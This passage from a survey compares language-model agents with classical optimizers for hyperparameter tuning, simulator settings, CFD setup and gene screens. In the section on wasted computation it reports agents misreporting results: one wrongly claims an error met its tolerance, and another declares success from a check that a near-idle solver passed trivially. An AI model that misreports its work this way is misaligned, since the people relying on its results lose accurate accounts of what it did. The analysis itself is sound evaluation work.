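Some of these differences are too small to be meaningful with three seeds. The standard error of the difference between two averages is about √((s₁² + s₂²)/2), where s₁ and s₂ are the two spreads. The published spreads appear to average the squared deviations over all three seeds, which makes them slightly too small, so the formula divides by two instead of three. With so few runs, a difference should be at least about three standard errors to be reliable.

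TPE clearly beats the agent with 14 settings, by 0.0136 or ten standard errors. Its lead over Opus 4.6 editing code is only 0.0002, less than a tenth of a standard error. That is too small to show that TPE is better, although Ferreira and colleagues write that Opus 4.6 still falls short of it. Even TPE's lead over Qwen3.5-27B editing code is only 1.3 standard errors.

The agent that tuned a fixed list of 14 settings did badly because it hardly searched. With each setting's range scaled to length 1, the agent moved an average of 0.06 between consecutive trials, while TPE moved 0.41. After 24 hours, the agent had improved on Karpathy's settings by less than 0.001. Ferreira and colleagues did not try Opus 4.6 on this version of the task, so the result is weak evidence of how a stronger model would do with a fixed list.

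### Memory failures and record-keeping

A trial crashes if the model has too many layers or the batch is too large for the GPU's memory. A search method that keeps track of earlier trials should learn to avoid such settings. TPE and CMA-ES evidently did, with failure rates of 11% and 16%. Random search, which ignores earlier results, failed 56% of the time, and the two versions of LLAMBO failed about as often. Ferreira and colleagues take LLAMBO's failure rate as a sign that small and mid-sized language models fail to keep track of earlier trials, even when given the full history.

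The 48% can fairly be read as a sign of how well the model keeps track, because the version true to its paper showed the model its failed trials. The 61% can't be read the same way because, according to the paper, the Optuna version hid failed trials from the model's predictions, so the model could hardly learn from them. Qwen3.5-27B also crashed only 12% of the time when it edited code. How well a model keeps track seems to depend on the scaffold as well as the model.

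Each crash took less than 30 seconds, so LLAMBO had time for 496 trials, of which about 258 finished. TPE finished about 282 of 317. LLAMBO did much worse than TPE with nearly as many completed runs, so lost training time can explain only a small part of the gap. SMAC performed nearly as well as TPE even though more than a third of its trials failed.

### How Centaur combines the two

Three quantities describe the bell-shaped distribution from which CMA-ES draws its trials. The mean μ is the centre of the search, the step size σ sets how widely it spreads, and the covariance matrix C records which settings tend to change together. All three are easy to write into a prompt, which is why Ferreira and colleagues chose CMA-ES over TPE or a Gaussian process. Each trial then runs as follows:

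1. CMA-ES draws a proposal x from the distribution N(μ, σ²C).
2. On 30% of trials, chosen at random, the language model receives the proposal, together with μ, σ, C, the five best configurations and the last 20 trials. It can keep the proposal or replace it.
3. The training script runs for five minutes with the chosen settings.
4. CMA-ES updates μ, σ and C from the result, even if the settings came from the language model.

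Qwen3.5-27B replaced CMA-ES's proposal every time. In one trial, CMA-ES had proposed long-range attention in every layer and batch sizes of 61 and 133,143. The model switched to short-range attention, which needs less memory, and rounded the batch sizes to 64 and 131,072, powers of two that suit the hardware. CMA-ES could have found these changes only by trial and error. The revised configuration got the best score of that run so far.

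With Opus 4.6, Centaur reached 0.9739, the best average in the study. Its lead over TPE is 0.0029, or 1.8 standard errors, which is promising but not conclusive. With Qwen3.5-27B, its lead over TPE is well within the noise.

It is also unclear how much the language model's knowledge contributed. In the run that Ferreira and colleagues examined, the model chose 32% of the trials and produced 25% of the improvements (6 of 24). They count this in its favour, although a trial from CMA-ES was slightly more likely to set a new best score. The model could still have helped indirectly by giving CMA-ES better results to learn from.

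Centaur scored 0.9744 when a version of Qwen3.5 with 0.8 billion parameters chose 10% of the trials, almost as good as with Opus 4.6 at 30%. Part of the benefit could therefore come from any occasional disturbance that helps CMA-ES when its search stalls. Replacing the model's proposals with random changes would test this, but Ferreira and colleagues report no such control. When the model chose 80% of the trials, Centaur's score worsened to 0.9849 with the 0.8-billion-parameter model and 0.9902 with Qwen3.5-27B.

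### Ten thousand experiments on dashcam video

Another March 2026 analysis, Xiaoyi Li's *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning*, reached a more favourable conclusion about agents. It examined 10,469 experiments on recognizing collisions in dashcam videos, which Claude Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro ran over 27 days. The agents chose among six networks for extracting features from the video, five ways of processing those features over time, four ways of pooling them, three loss functions and 300 combinations of training settings. This gave them 108,000 possible combinations, before counting continuous settings such as the learning rate.

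The choice of architecture accounted for 94% of the variation in scores, and other settings for 6%. The best 100 experiments all extracted features with V-JEPA 2, a network trained on video, while 92% of the worst 100 used a network designed for still images. Xiaoyi Li concludes that the agents were discovering architectures and not just tuning numbers.

The 94% shows that architecture matters in this space, but an agent that chose architectures at random could have produced a similar figure. V-JEPA 2 was one of only six options, so random search would pick it about eight times in 50 trials, and the best random search results all used it. TPE can also choose from a list, so a classical method could have found the same architecture.

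The agents and random search were not compared on equal terms. After 50 experiments, the agents' best average precision, a measure of how well a model ranks collisions above other clips, was 0.985, and random search's was 0.965. But the agents' count starts after the last of four bug fixes, when they had already run about 7,500 experiments, while random search started with none. TPE did slightly better than the agents, but it could choose only from configurations they had already tried, so that comparison wasn't equal either.

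The bugs may be the more useful finding. Over the whole campaign, the best score rose mainly in jumps that followed software repairs. An optimizer that only adjusts settings would have kept searching with the broken code. The system also used a language model to diagnose crashed experiments, and 52 of its 64 attempted repairs worked the first time.

### When a few good guesses are enough

In March 2026, Yitao Li's *Greedy Is a Strong Default* tested Opus 4.6 on much shorter searches. The agent reads the training diagnostics, proposes a change, and keeps it only if the score on held-out data improves. It stops after two rounds in a row without progress. One task was to write rules for classifying breast tumours. The other three were to tune 16 settings for training an image classifier, 8 for fine-tuning a small language model, and 12 for predicting income with XGBoost, which combines many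 decision trees.

The agent's results below are averages over three runs. The other methods had one search each.

| Task | Method | Test score | Training runs or evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | Agent | 85.2% | about 8 |
| | Random search | 85.5% | 30 |
| | SMAC | 84.0% | 30 |
| Fine-tuning | Agent | 92.4% | about 9 |
| | Random search | 92.1% | 20 |
| | TPE | 92.2% | 20 |
| XGBoost | Agent | 0.9314 | about 13 |
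| | Random search | 0.9299 | 50 |
| | TPE | 0.9301 | 50 |
| | CMA-ES | 0.9317 | 50 |

Yitao Li reports that the agent's best XGBoost run matched CMA-ES with a third of the evaluations, but warns that three runs are too few to reliably detect differences below about 0.005. By that standard, all the XGBoost results are tied, including the untuned default at 0.9292. The savings in evaluations are also uncertain because the table shows results for TPE and CMA-ES only after their full budgets, and they may have been just as good after 13 evaluations.

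The evidence that the agent avoids terrible settings is stronger. On the image classifier, accuracy was below 15% in 60% of random search's trials and 33% of SMAC's, but in none of the agent's roughly 25 trials. On every task, most of the agent's improvement came in the first round, so it was probably due mostly to prior knowledge.

More elaborate searches, which either accepted some worse results to try to escape a dead end or ran three agents in parallel, took two to three times as many evaluations and gained nothing on XGBoost. The knowledge that gives an agent a good start can also keep it from looking elsewhere. All of the agents ended up with similar, conventional settings, while CMA-ES found an unusual combination with deeper trees that none of them tried.

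### Why the conclusions differ

Much of the disagreement comes from where each search started. Karpathy had already chosen good settings for autoresearch, so few textbook improvements remained. The fine-tuning task started with a very low learning rate, which the agent could raise fivefold in its first round to gain about four percentage points.

A good first guess also matters more in a run of ten trials than in a run of 300, where an optimizer has time to learn from its own data. The models were set up differently too. Qwen3.5-27B worked without its reasoning mode or any tools, whereas Opus 4.6 in *Greedy Is a Strong Default* could read logs and run code. An engineer with a crude starting point and ten training runs would probably do well with an agent. For one with good starting settings, sensible ranges and 300 runs, there was little reason in March 2026 to give up TPE.

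### Tests with newer models

Huai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHPOBench*, tested very short searches on 30 published machine-learning projects. Each method saw a baseline run and then had five trials with the same list of settings. The score for a task is

(final result − baseline) / (published result − baseline),

limited to between −1 and 1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.407 and GPT-5.5 averaged 0.305. The best classical method, a variant of Bayesian optimization called BOHB, averaged 0.018, random search −0.034 and TPE −0.113.

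The gap is large, but the scoring creates part of it. Huai and colleagues scored the fifth trial, although anyone using these methods would keep the best of the five. For random search, the fifth trial is just another random draw, and TPE may still be exploring. The agents also saw training logs and a description of the task, and the commercial models had only one run each. The test supports the view that agents make better early guesses, but it exaggerates their advantage.

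In another test from July 2026, Brunzema, Tiao and colleagues gave an agent called Sara a Bayesian optimizer as a tool (*Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch*). Sara can ask the optimizer for suggestions, check its predictions and narrow the search range, but Sara makes the final choice of every trial. The table shows the median gap to the best possible result over ten seeds on three neural-network tuning tasks, where lower is better. Ax is an established Bayesian optimization program, and Centaur and LLAMBO ran on Claude Opus 4.8.

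| Task | Evenly spread trials | Ax | Centaur | LLAMBO | Sara, Opus 4.8 | Sara, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airlines | 2.29 | 1.30 | 2.78 | 1.21 | 1.21 | 1.00 |
| Covertype | 10.40 | 3.63 | 9.36 | 3.38 | 3.50 | 3.41 |
| Dionis | 12.52 | 3.01 | 15.57 | 4.95 | 2.60 | 2.42 |

Centaur, the winner in March, did worse than Ax on all three tasks and on every other problem for which Brunzema and colleagues report its results. On two of the three tasks, it also did worse than trials spread evenly over the range. They suggest that its opening phase, which uses CMA-ES alone, delays the benefit of the language model. CMA-ES also needs many trials to learn the shape of a problem, so Centaur may do well only in long searches.

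Sara did somewhat better than Ax here, but it had a description of the task and Ax did not. On disguised mathematical functions, where Sara received no description, Sara with Opus 4.8 performed about as well as Ax. Giving the agent an optimizer therefore seems to keep the classical method's reliability, and prior knowledge improves the results when it is relevant.

### What an equal budget leaves out

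When methods get equal training time and search the same list of settings, a test can show which one finds the best score on that list. The budget often leaves out the language model's time and cost. Ferreira and colleagues, for example, counted only training time. If a model took one minute to write each proposal, 300 proposals would add five hours, enough for TPE to run 60 more trials. The omission matters less when each trial takes a day, as with some computationally demanding simulators.

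Someone also has to choose which hyperparameters to search and their ranges. More than half of the random trials on autoresearch ran out of memory, so the ranges included many models too large for the GPU. Narrower ranges would have helped the classical methods. An agent that can estimate a model's memory use before running it depends less on the chosen ranges.

The biggest limitation of searching a fixed list of hyperparameters is that it excludes every other change. *Auto-Research Arena* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2026) adapted Karpathy's setup in October to reward efficiency. In each of nine tasks, the search had 100 experiments to reduce one quantity, such as the model's size or memory use, while keeping the score below 1.05 bits per byte. Agents using Claude Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra could rewrite the code, while TPE could only adjust a fixed set of hyperparameters. The agents below follow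 the simplest procedure in the study, trying one change at a time and keeping it if it helps.

| Cost to reduce | Starting program | TPE | Agent, Opus 5 | Agent, GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters (millions) | 50.3 | 26.4 | 15.2 | 15.3 |
| Peak training memory (GiB) | 44.0 | 5.9 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| Training time to reach 1.05 (seconds) | 600 | 510 | 210 | 330 |
| Time to generate text (milliseconds) | 465 | 231 | 99 | 72 |

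TPE came last on all nine tasks against six agent systems using Opus 5. Many of the agents' best changes were outside TPE's search space, so it did not necessarily search badly. For example, agents shrank the model by storing one block of the network and applying it eight times instead of storing eight different blocks, and no setting of depth or learning rate produces that design. Each search used only one random seed, but most of the gaps are far larger than the differences between seeds in Ferreira and colleagues' test.

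Agents that could edit code did not always get better results. With GPT-6 Astra, two of the six agent systems produced larger models than TPE did. The simple procedure in the table came second overall with both language models, ahead of several more elaborate ones. This agrees with Yitao Li's finding for Opus 4.6.

An equal budget of short trials also favours changes that help early in training. *Auto-Research Arena* trained each model for ten minutes, then retrained six of the winning programs for an hour. All six finished behind the starting program, although four had been ahead of it until somewhere between 42 and 51 minutes. One reason is that the agents had set the learning rate to fall almost to zero too early for a longer run. Their ideas transferred to longer training better than their exact settings did. A new search that combined ideas from the earlier ones, and used hour-long training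 runs from the outset, reached 0.9112 bits per byte, compared with 0.9295 for the starting program at the same size.

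## Running simulators when computation has a price

Counting trials compares search methods fairly only if every trial takes about the same amount of computation. Karpathy's autoresearch meets this condition because every training run lasts five minutes. With many simulators, though, the agent can choose how finely to compute, and that choice can make one run take thousands of times more computation than another.

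### Physical parameters and numerical settings

The physical parameters of a simulation, such as the heat capacity of a cup of coffee, describe the object being simulated. The numerical settings describe how the computer approximates the equations, and include the grid spacing, the time step and the tolerance at which an iterative solver stops. Engineers can't find the right grid spacing by measuring the cup, so they refine the grid until further refinement barely changes the result. The best setting is the coarsest one that passes this test, since anything finer wastes computation.

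Suppose a program computes how heat passes through a cup's ceramic wall, 5 millimetres thick, over ten minutes. It divides the wall into cells of width Δx and moves forward in time steps of Δt. In the simplest method, the steps can be no longer than

Δt = Δx² / 2α,

where α, about 1 square millimetre per second for ceramic, measures how fast heat spreads. Cells 0.5 millimetres wide allow steps of 0.125 seconds, so the program updates 10 cells 4,800 times, which makes 48,000 updates. Halving the width gives 20 cells and 19,200 steps, or 384,000 updates. The cost is eight times higher, because there are twice as many cells and four times as many steps. One run at a quarter of the original width costs as much as 64 runs at the original width. In two dimensions each halving multiplies the cost by 16, and in three dimensions by 32.

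### Guessing settings against a plain scan

*SimulCost* (Cao, Lai and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, measures how well language models handle this trade-off. It comes from a different team than Lens-Orchestra. For 11 simulators of fluids, heat, solids and plasmas, it derives formulas that count the main arithmetic operations, so the measured amount of computation does not depend on the computer. It times a twelfth, the plasma code EPOCH, on one machine and keeps those results separate.

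In each task, the model chooses one setting while the others stay fixed. It gets one guess in 2,643 tasks and up to ten trials in 2,304. After each trial, it learns whether the result passed, how large the error was and how much computation it has used so far.

The baseline is a plain scan. For most settings, it starts coarse and keeps refining by a fixed factor, usually two, until two successive results agree. A model succeeds if its output is close enough to the output the scan found, with a low, medium or high accuracy requirement. Its efficiency on a task is

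E = (reference cost / model's cost) × S,

where S is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. For a single guess, the reference is the cheapest adequate run that the scan found. For trial and error, it is the cost of the whole scan.

A scan like this is hard to improve on. If each doubling of the resolution takes eight times as much compute as the one before, all the earlier runs together add only about 14% to the compute used by the last one. A model that instead picks a grid twice as fine as necessary uses eight times as much compute as it needs.

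The table gives the results for the 11 simulators. The cost columns refer to trial and error, with the scan's cost set to 1.

| Model | First guess succeeded | Succeeded within ten trials | Cost, successes only | Cost, failures included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 62% | 81% | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 66% | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 49% | 77% | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 46% | 68% | 1.7 | 1.0 |
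| Llama-3-70B | 45% | 71% | 2.3 | 2.9 |

When high accuracy was required, only 34 to 50% of first guesses succeeded, because a stricter requirement leaves a narrower range of acceptable settings. Trial and error was almost as successful at high accuracy as at low.

The last column makes some models look more efficient than they are. A search that stops early on a coarse grid uses little computation but produces nothing useful, so including such failures can lower the average. The scan never fails on this benchmark because Cao and colleagues kept only the tasks it had solved.

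On EPOCH, the results were more favourable for one model, GPT-OSS-120B, which succeeded on 95% of the trial-and-error tasks in less than a third of the scan's computing time. GPT-5 succeeded on 78% but took about five times as long as the scan in computing time.

All five models date from 2024 or 2025, and the evidence on stronger ones comes from other tasks. Claude Sonnet 5 needed about half as many simulations as Bayesian optimization in the cosmology test, but it was adjusting physical parameters. *GPUPhysBench* (2026) had agents write simulation programs for graphics processors. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both wrote correct programs for all 50 tasks, but only 22% of Opus 5's programs and 16% of Sol's reached 90% of the speed of an expert's program. The remaining difficulty on tasks like these is making correct code run fast.

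### How searches waste computation

Cao and colleagues publish logs of several failed searches, mostly without naming the model. In one, the task was to choose the grid resolution for a two-dimensional flow. The first trial, at a resolution of 20, already passed. The model then doubled the resolution five times, to 640, although its instructions warned that every trial added to the cost. The trials at 40, 80, 160 and 320 also passed, and the last one failed. The search used about 15,000 times as much computation as its first trial, which had been good enough. (The paper puts the increase at "over 1500x", but its own figures give ten times that.)

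Another search had to find the grid spacing for a heated plate, with an error of at most 0.0003. At a spacing of 0.025, the error was 0.000307. The model then tried 0.024, 0.023, 0.0245 and 0.0248 before stopping and wrongly stating that 0.000307 met the requirement. The spacings 0.025, 0.0245 and 0.0248 all took the same number of iterations and the same amount of computation, so the solver had apparently rounded them to the same grid, and the model had run the same simulation three times. Earlier in the search, halving the spacing had cut the error to about a quarter, which suggests that 0.02 might have been enough. The scan chose 0.01. A single run at that spacing takes more than twice as much computation as the model's whole search, so the failed search can look efficient if only computation is counted.

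A third search passed the test even though the solver had barely run. The model had to set the tolerance at which the solver stops, and it chose one so loose that the solver stopped after one iteration. The check repeated the run with a tolerance ten times stricter, but that run also stopped after one iteration. The two results were therefore identical, so the measured error was zero and the model reported success. The output included the iteration count, so the model could have noticed the problem.

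Prior knowledge also caused some of the failures. One setting controls how strongly a flow solver smooths sharp fronts. In 134 tasks that allowed a single guess at this setting, Llama-3-70B chose 1.5 every time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 87% of cases, but the scan usually gave 1.0. Since 1.5 is a common textbook choice, the models seem to have recalled it without considering the problem. More reasoning did not reliably help GPT-5, the only model tested at several levels of effort.

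### Bayesian optimization and worked examples

With the same limit of ten trials, Bayesian optimization succeeded on 74% of tasks at low accuracy and 63% at high accuracy, compared with 76% and 73% for the average language model. Cao and colleagues also report that the language models had an "obvious advantage" in efficiency, especially at low accuracy, where they averaged 2.13 and Bayesian optimization averaged 1.05.

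Most of that lead comes from one simulator, the heated plate, where the language models averaged 16.81 and Bayesian optimization 6.13. Without the plate, the averages are about 0.66 and 0.55. At high accuracy, both averages are 0.71 even with the plate included.

Bayesian optimization wasted computation by trying extreme values early, when it had little data. A very fine grid usually passes, so trying one usually ended the search at once but used a lot of computation. The rule for choosing trials did not account for how much computation each would need. A common variant does this by dividing a trial's expected improvement by the computation it is predicted to need, and would have been a fairer baseline here.

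Engineers often keep records of past simulations, so Cao and colleagues also tested whether adding such records to the prompt as examples helps. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet and five of the simulators, examples from all three accuracy levels raised the success rate of first guesses from 47% to 75%, but lowered the success rate within ten trials from 64% to 46%. A model with ten trials could have made the same good first guess and stopped, so the examples must have made the later search worse. Cao and colleagues think the examples kept the model too close to the values shown. First guesses also took less computation to run when the examples included how much computation each simulation used.

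### When a scan is enough

Cao and colleagues advise engineers to let the model call a scanning algorithm for high-accuracy work, because the model's own trial and error uses more computation. When they started the scan from the model's guess, the success rate rose by about nine percentage points, but the scan used about twice as much computation as a plain one. The guesses were often finer than necessary. In one case, Claude 3.7 Sonnet set the time-step control to 0.10 when 0.50 would have done, which made the search use 14 times as much computation. A scan that only moves towards finer values can't correct a start that is already too fine, so it should start coarse.

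The comparison also favours the scan because each task has only one unknown setting, and in most tasks a finer value is always at least as accurate. With 20 values per setting, scanning one setting takes 20 runs, but scanning three jointly takes 8,000. Many of the calibration problems in earlier sections have ten or more unknowns, which makes a full scan impossible. *SimulCost* is therefore good evidence about choosing a grid, but weak evidence about estimating physical parameters such as an electrode's porosity.

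The published computation figures probably make the models look more efficient than they are, because they leave out the finer run that checks each trial. For the first trial on the heated plate, that check took 13 times as much computation as the run it checked. A scan that doubles the resolution at each step can reuse each check as its next trial, whereas a model that jumps between values such as 0.024 and 0.023 needs a new check every time.

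### How a coding agent learns to operate a simulator

A short script can run a scan without a language model, but preparing the simulation is harder to automate. Most research simulators read an input deck, a set of text files that specify the mesh, materials, boundary conditions and solver in the simulator's own vocabulary. A misspelled name or missing file can stop the run.

In June 2026, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters*, presented SIGA, an add-on for general coding agents such as Claude Code. It leaves the model and its loop unchanged and adds up to four things:

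- a search tool for the simulator's manual and example files
- a short sheet of common names and patterns that is always in the prompt
- a validator that the agent can call while it writes
- a completion gate, which runs a similar check when the agent tries to finish and sends it back if the files are incomplete or invalid

The main test used DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GEOS, a simulator for underground processes such as carbon dioxide storage. Ho and colleagues scored each deck from 0 to 1 by its similarity to an expert's. On ten harder tasks, the best version of the adapter raised the average score from 0.720 to 0.789. The whole increase came from two tasks, whose scores rose from 0.355 to 0.761 and from 0.541 to 0.825. The agent gained little on the other eight, so the adapter mainly prevented occasional severe failures, such as a file the simulator could not read.

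More tools did not always help. On 17 easier tasks, the search tool lowered the average score by 0.037. In an earlier version, the agent had to look up the sheet of names with a tool and never did, so the sheet became useful only when Ho and colleagues put it in the prompt. In *From Research Question to Scientific Workflow*, Balis, Orzechowski and colleagues (2026) found a larger benefit from notes written for a genomics system, where the model only extracts the settings from a request and ordinary code builds the run. With Claude Opus 4.6, the notes raised the share of fully correct settings from 44% to 83%.

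The most useful part of SIGA depends on the simulator. For OpenFOAM, a fluid dynamics package, the completion gate gave almost all the benefit, raising the score by about 0.17. For LAMMPS, the molecular dynamics program, the scripts were already complete but contained wrong values, so the sheet and search tool mattered more. The full adapter raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's average grade on LAMMPS from 4.6 to 7.8 out of 10. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which started with fewer such mistakes, rose only from 6.3 to 6.9. Each LAMMPS result comes from one run of nine tasks, graded by Sonnet 4.6.

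Ho and colleagues also asked a geoscientist who was new to GEOS to write one of the simpler decks. The geoscientist took about three hours to reach a score of 0.93, while the agent reached at least 0.90 in about five minutes. This comparison covers only one person and one task.

None of these scores comes from running the simulation. Ho and colleagues warn that a deck with a score of 0.8 may not run, and a deck with a single wrong permeability among hundreds of values would score close to 1. On the easier GEOS tasks, one version of the adapter reduced the number of runs that failed mainly because of missing sections from six to three out of 51, but the number that failed because of wrong values only fell from 12 to 11. A validator can check that a permeability is present and numeric, but not that it is right for the rock.

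Agents also rarely asked for missing values. Ho and colleagues removed details from the task descriptions and let the agent consult a simulated supervisor, another language model that had the full description. The agent consulted the supervisor in only 2 of 64 runs, and otherwise mostly copied values from similar examples.

### Fluid dynamics: from a finished run to a correct one

Somasekharan, Yue and colleagues (2025) ran the simulations in *CFDLLMBench*. Their FoamBench has 110 basic OpenFOAM cases, all variations on the software's tutorials, and 16 advanced ones, in which the agent must also build the geometry and mesh and choose a turbulence model. A case counts as a success if it runs and its normalized squared error against an expert's solution is at most 10%.

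The best system combined Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, with retrieval of similar cases and a reviewer that read the errors. On the basic cases, 84% of its simulations ran but only 34% were correct. On the advanced cases, 63% ran and 25% were correct. When the model had to write all the files in one attempt, without retrieval or a reviewer, it succeeded on less than 5% of the basic cases.

Most of the remaining errors did not crash the solver. Somasekharan and colleagues mention unsuitable numerical schemes and inconsistent boundary conditions. In one advanced case, the agent built the wrong geometry even though the prompt gave the positions of two square obstacles in the flow. *A Preliminary Assessment of Coding Agents for CFD Workflows* (February 2026) reports the same pattern. OpenFOAM's detailed error logs helped agents repair crashes, but an obstacle missing from the mesh could go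 unnoticed.

These scores are now mostly of historical interest. In January, *Towards LLM-enabled autonomous combustion research* (2026) reported a 44% success rate on the advanced cases (7 of 16, compared with the earlier 4). In Shi and Zhang's test, Claude Opus 4.6 solved nearly all of what were apparently the basic cases, so current models can handle routine cases. In September, *OSWorld-Science* (2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on more varied work, with 146 tasks in which agents had to operate OpenFOAM and other scientific programs from screenshots. The strongest agent's success rate was about 70% on average and about 40% on the hardest tasks.

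Comparing several simulations is harder to get right. In *Does a completed simulation run mean a usable urban wind result*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested an agent in November on 30 OpenFOAM tasks about wind around buildings. A typical task changes one factor, such as the roughness of the ground, and holds everything else fixed. The agent earned at least 60 points, the maximum for complete files and records, on 28 tasks, but it earned any credit for its numbers on only 6. An independent program checked those numbers by recalculating them from the raw output and comparing them with a reference. A file left over from an earlier run, or an unintended change in conditions between cases, can spoil such a comparison without stopping the solver.

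Qu and colleagues then added software that checks the conditions and recalculates the numbers while the agent works. With this software and the same model and budget, the agent earned numerical credit on 17 tasks, up from 6, and took an average of 105 steps, down from 130.

*CFD Forge* (2026) goes further by using fixed code instead of the language model to decide whether to accept a result. The model plans the case and proposes changes, while the code also controls how the mesh is refined. This follows the advice from *SimulCost*, since refining a mesh step by step is a scan. However, the code could accept a well-converged simulation of the wrong building.

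## Experiments that change what the agent is told

A good score alone does not show whether an agent learned from its results or started with good guesses from its training and hardly used the results. In the coffee example, an agent might try k = 0.085 first because it remembers a typical cooling rate, and it would score as well as one that found the value from its results. It would have no such memory to draw on for a cup made of an unfamiliar material.

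Researchers can separate them by altering the agent's information and checking whether its choices get worse. They can attach the wrong results to its trials, hide the results, disguise the names of the options, or delete the record of earlier trials. Chen and colleagues' battery ablation was a small test of this kind, and the error doubled when the agent received only a single score. The larger tests come from biology and chemistry, where the agent chooses experiments and looks up the results in a table of existing measurements instead of running a simulator.

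### Shuffled results

Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025), in *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, tested BioDiscoveryAgent, which looks for genes that change a cell's behaviour when switched off. Each of their five datasets covers more than 18,000 genes. In each of five rounds, the agent names 128 genes, then receives each gene's measured effect and a label showing whether the effect was large enough to count as a hit.

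In the shuffled version, each tested gene gets the result of some other gene. The agent sees the same range of values, but the values are no longer informative about the genes they are attached to. An agent that learns from its results should therefore find fewer hits.

The table gives the average number of hits over five runs. Linear UCB and the Gaussian process are classical methods, and the last column shows a hybrid that Gupta and colleagues propose.

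| Dataset | Random choice | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, true results | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, shuffled results | Linear UCB | Gaussian process | Hybrid with Claude 4 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IL2 | 23.8 | 59.4 | 57.6 | 110 | 139 | 179.4 |
| IFNG | 26 | 78.8 | 79.4 | 98 | 24 | 95.2 |
| Carnevale | 35 | 43.8 | 42 | 51 | 20.4 | 68.2 |
| Sanchez | 32.2 | 31.6 | 33.8 | 75 | 24.6 | 63.6 |
| Sanchez Down | 34.6 | 51.8 | 57.6 | 87 | 33 | 47.2 |

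Across the five datasets, Claude 3.5 Sonnet found about 265 hits with true results and 270 with shuffled ones. Its prior knowledge was clearly useful on IL2 and IFNG, where it found two to three times as many hits as random choice even with shuffled results. On Sanchez, it did no better than random choice even with true results. The paper doesn't report how much the hit counts varied between runs, so true results could still have helped by a few per cent.

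Gupta and colleagues also shuffled the results for two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2-7B, and the agents again did slightly better on average with shuffled results. These two tests are less informative. Qwen-2-7B found fewer hits overall than random choice, so shuffling could not have lowered its performance much.

### Was there anything to learn?

One gene's result did help predict another's, so uninformative results don't explain why shuffling made no difference. Linear UCB, a classical method, describes each gene by a list of numbers, fits a linear formula to the results so far, and picks genes with a high predicted effect or high uncertainty. It beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet on all five datasets.

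Not all classical methods had this advantage. The Gaussian process was the best non-hybrid method on IL2 but did worse than random choice on the other four datasets. The description of the genes also matters. When Linear UCB used numbers extracted from Llama-3.1-8B to describe them, it did worse than the Llama agent on two of the five datasets.

In the hybrid, the language model names only five genes per round, and a fixed rule fills the rest of the batch with the untested genes most similar to them. With Claude 4 Sonnet, the hybrid found 179 hits on IL2, compared with 65 for the same model in the original agent with a gene-similarity tool. Choosing the five genes at random gave 76 hits, so the model's choices mattered. The hybrid still beat Linear UCB on only two datasets. Gupta and colleagues did not test the hybrid with shuffled results, so Claude 4 Sonnet may have picked the five genes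 from what it already knew rather than from the results.

### The same test with a newer model

In March 2026, Wainrib, Bodinier and colleagues at the biotechnology company Owkin repeated the shuffle test in *Can AI Scientist Agents Learn from Lab-in-the-Loop Feedback?* and got the opposite result. They used a dataset of microscope images of dyed cells, each with one of about 8,000 genes switched off. The agent had ten rounds of 100 genes each to find those that alter a given image feature, such as the brightness of the nucleus. The team ran every condition ten times on each of ten features.

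| Information the agent received | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| No results | 20.1 hits | 20.4 hits |
| Shuffled results | not tested | 18.4 hits |
| True results | 21.8 hits | 29.3 hits |

Random choice found 11.0 hits. Sonnet 4.6 therefore gained about nine hits from true results, while the gain for Sonnet 4.5 was too small to distinguish from chance.

Sonnet 4.5 may have learned more than its score suggests. When it had results, about 45% of the genes it proposed were real but missing from the dataset, compared with 9% for Sonnet 4.6. The scaffold replaced invalid proposals with random ones, so an agent that correctly inferred which gene family to try next gained nothing if the genes it named from that family weren't in the dataset. But Sonnet 4.6 may also know more biology or reason better, and Wainrib and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate these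 causes.

The scaffold also extracted patterns from the results for the agent. It counted the prefixes, up to four letters long, of successful genes' names and showed the agent the five most common. Related genes often have similar names, so this list was a simple statistical summary of which gene families were working. The true-results agent had this summary, but the no-results agent did not. A run with the results but without the summary would show how much of the gain came from the model itself.

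### Hiding results instead of falsifying them

False results can make an agent perform worse than it would with no results, which makes a shuffle test harder to interpret. On one of Wainrib and colleagues' hardest features, Sonnet 4.6 found 12.8 hits with no results and only 7.6 with shuffled ones, because it pursued gene families that had not actually produced hits. The difference in performance between true and shuffled results therefore includes both the benefit of good information and the harm from bad information.

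*Biology-in-the-loop* (Edwards, De Brouwer and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by showing the agent which genes it has tested but not which were hits. The September test covers 20 gene screens, with ten rounds of 100 genes each. Each score is how many times more hits the agent found than random choice would.

| Model | With results | Without results |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.71 | 4.38 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4.00 | 3.65 |
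| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.86 | 3.55 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 3.00 | 2.72 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 2.65 | 2.32 |

All five models did 8% to 14% better with results, a much smaller gain than the 44% for Sonnet 4.6 on the cell images. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest score of any language model working alone, 4.81, but Edwards and colleagues did not run it without results.

The difference in gains may come from how much the models knew at the start. A gene screen comes with a description such as "resistance to the drug RSL3", and the literature already names many of the relevant genes. In one example, 12 of the first 99 genes were hits. A model has less prior knowledge to use when predicting the brightness of a nucleus under a particular dye, so it has more to learn from results. This is only a guess. Edwards and colleagues ran one of Wainrib and colleagues' agents on the gene screens, where it scored 2.76, but did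 not report running it with the results hidden.

Prior knowledge alone helped more here than results combined with little prior knowledge. Two optimizers that fit a new statistical model to each screen scored 2.41 and 2.59, well below Gemini 3.1 Pro when it could not see its results.

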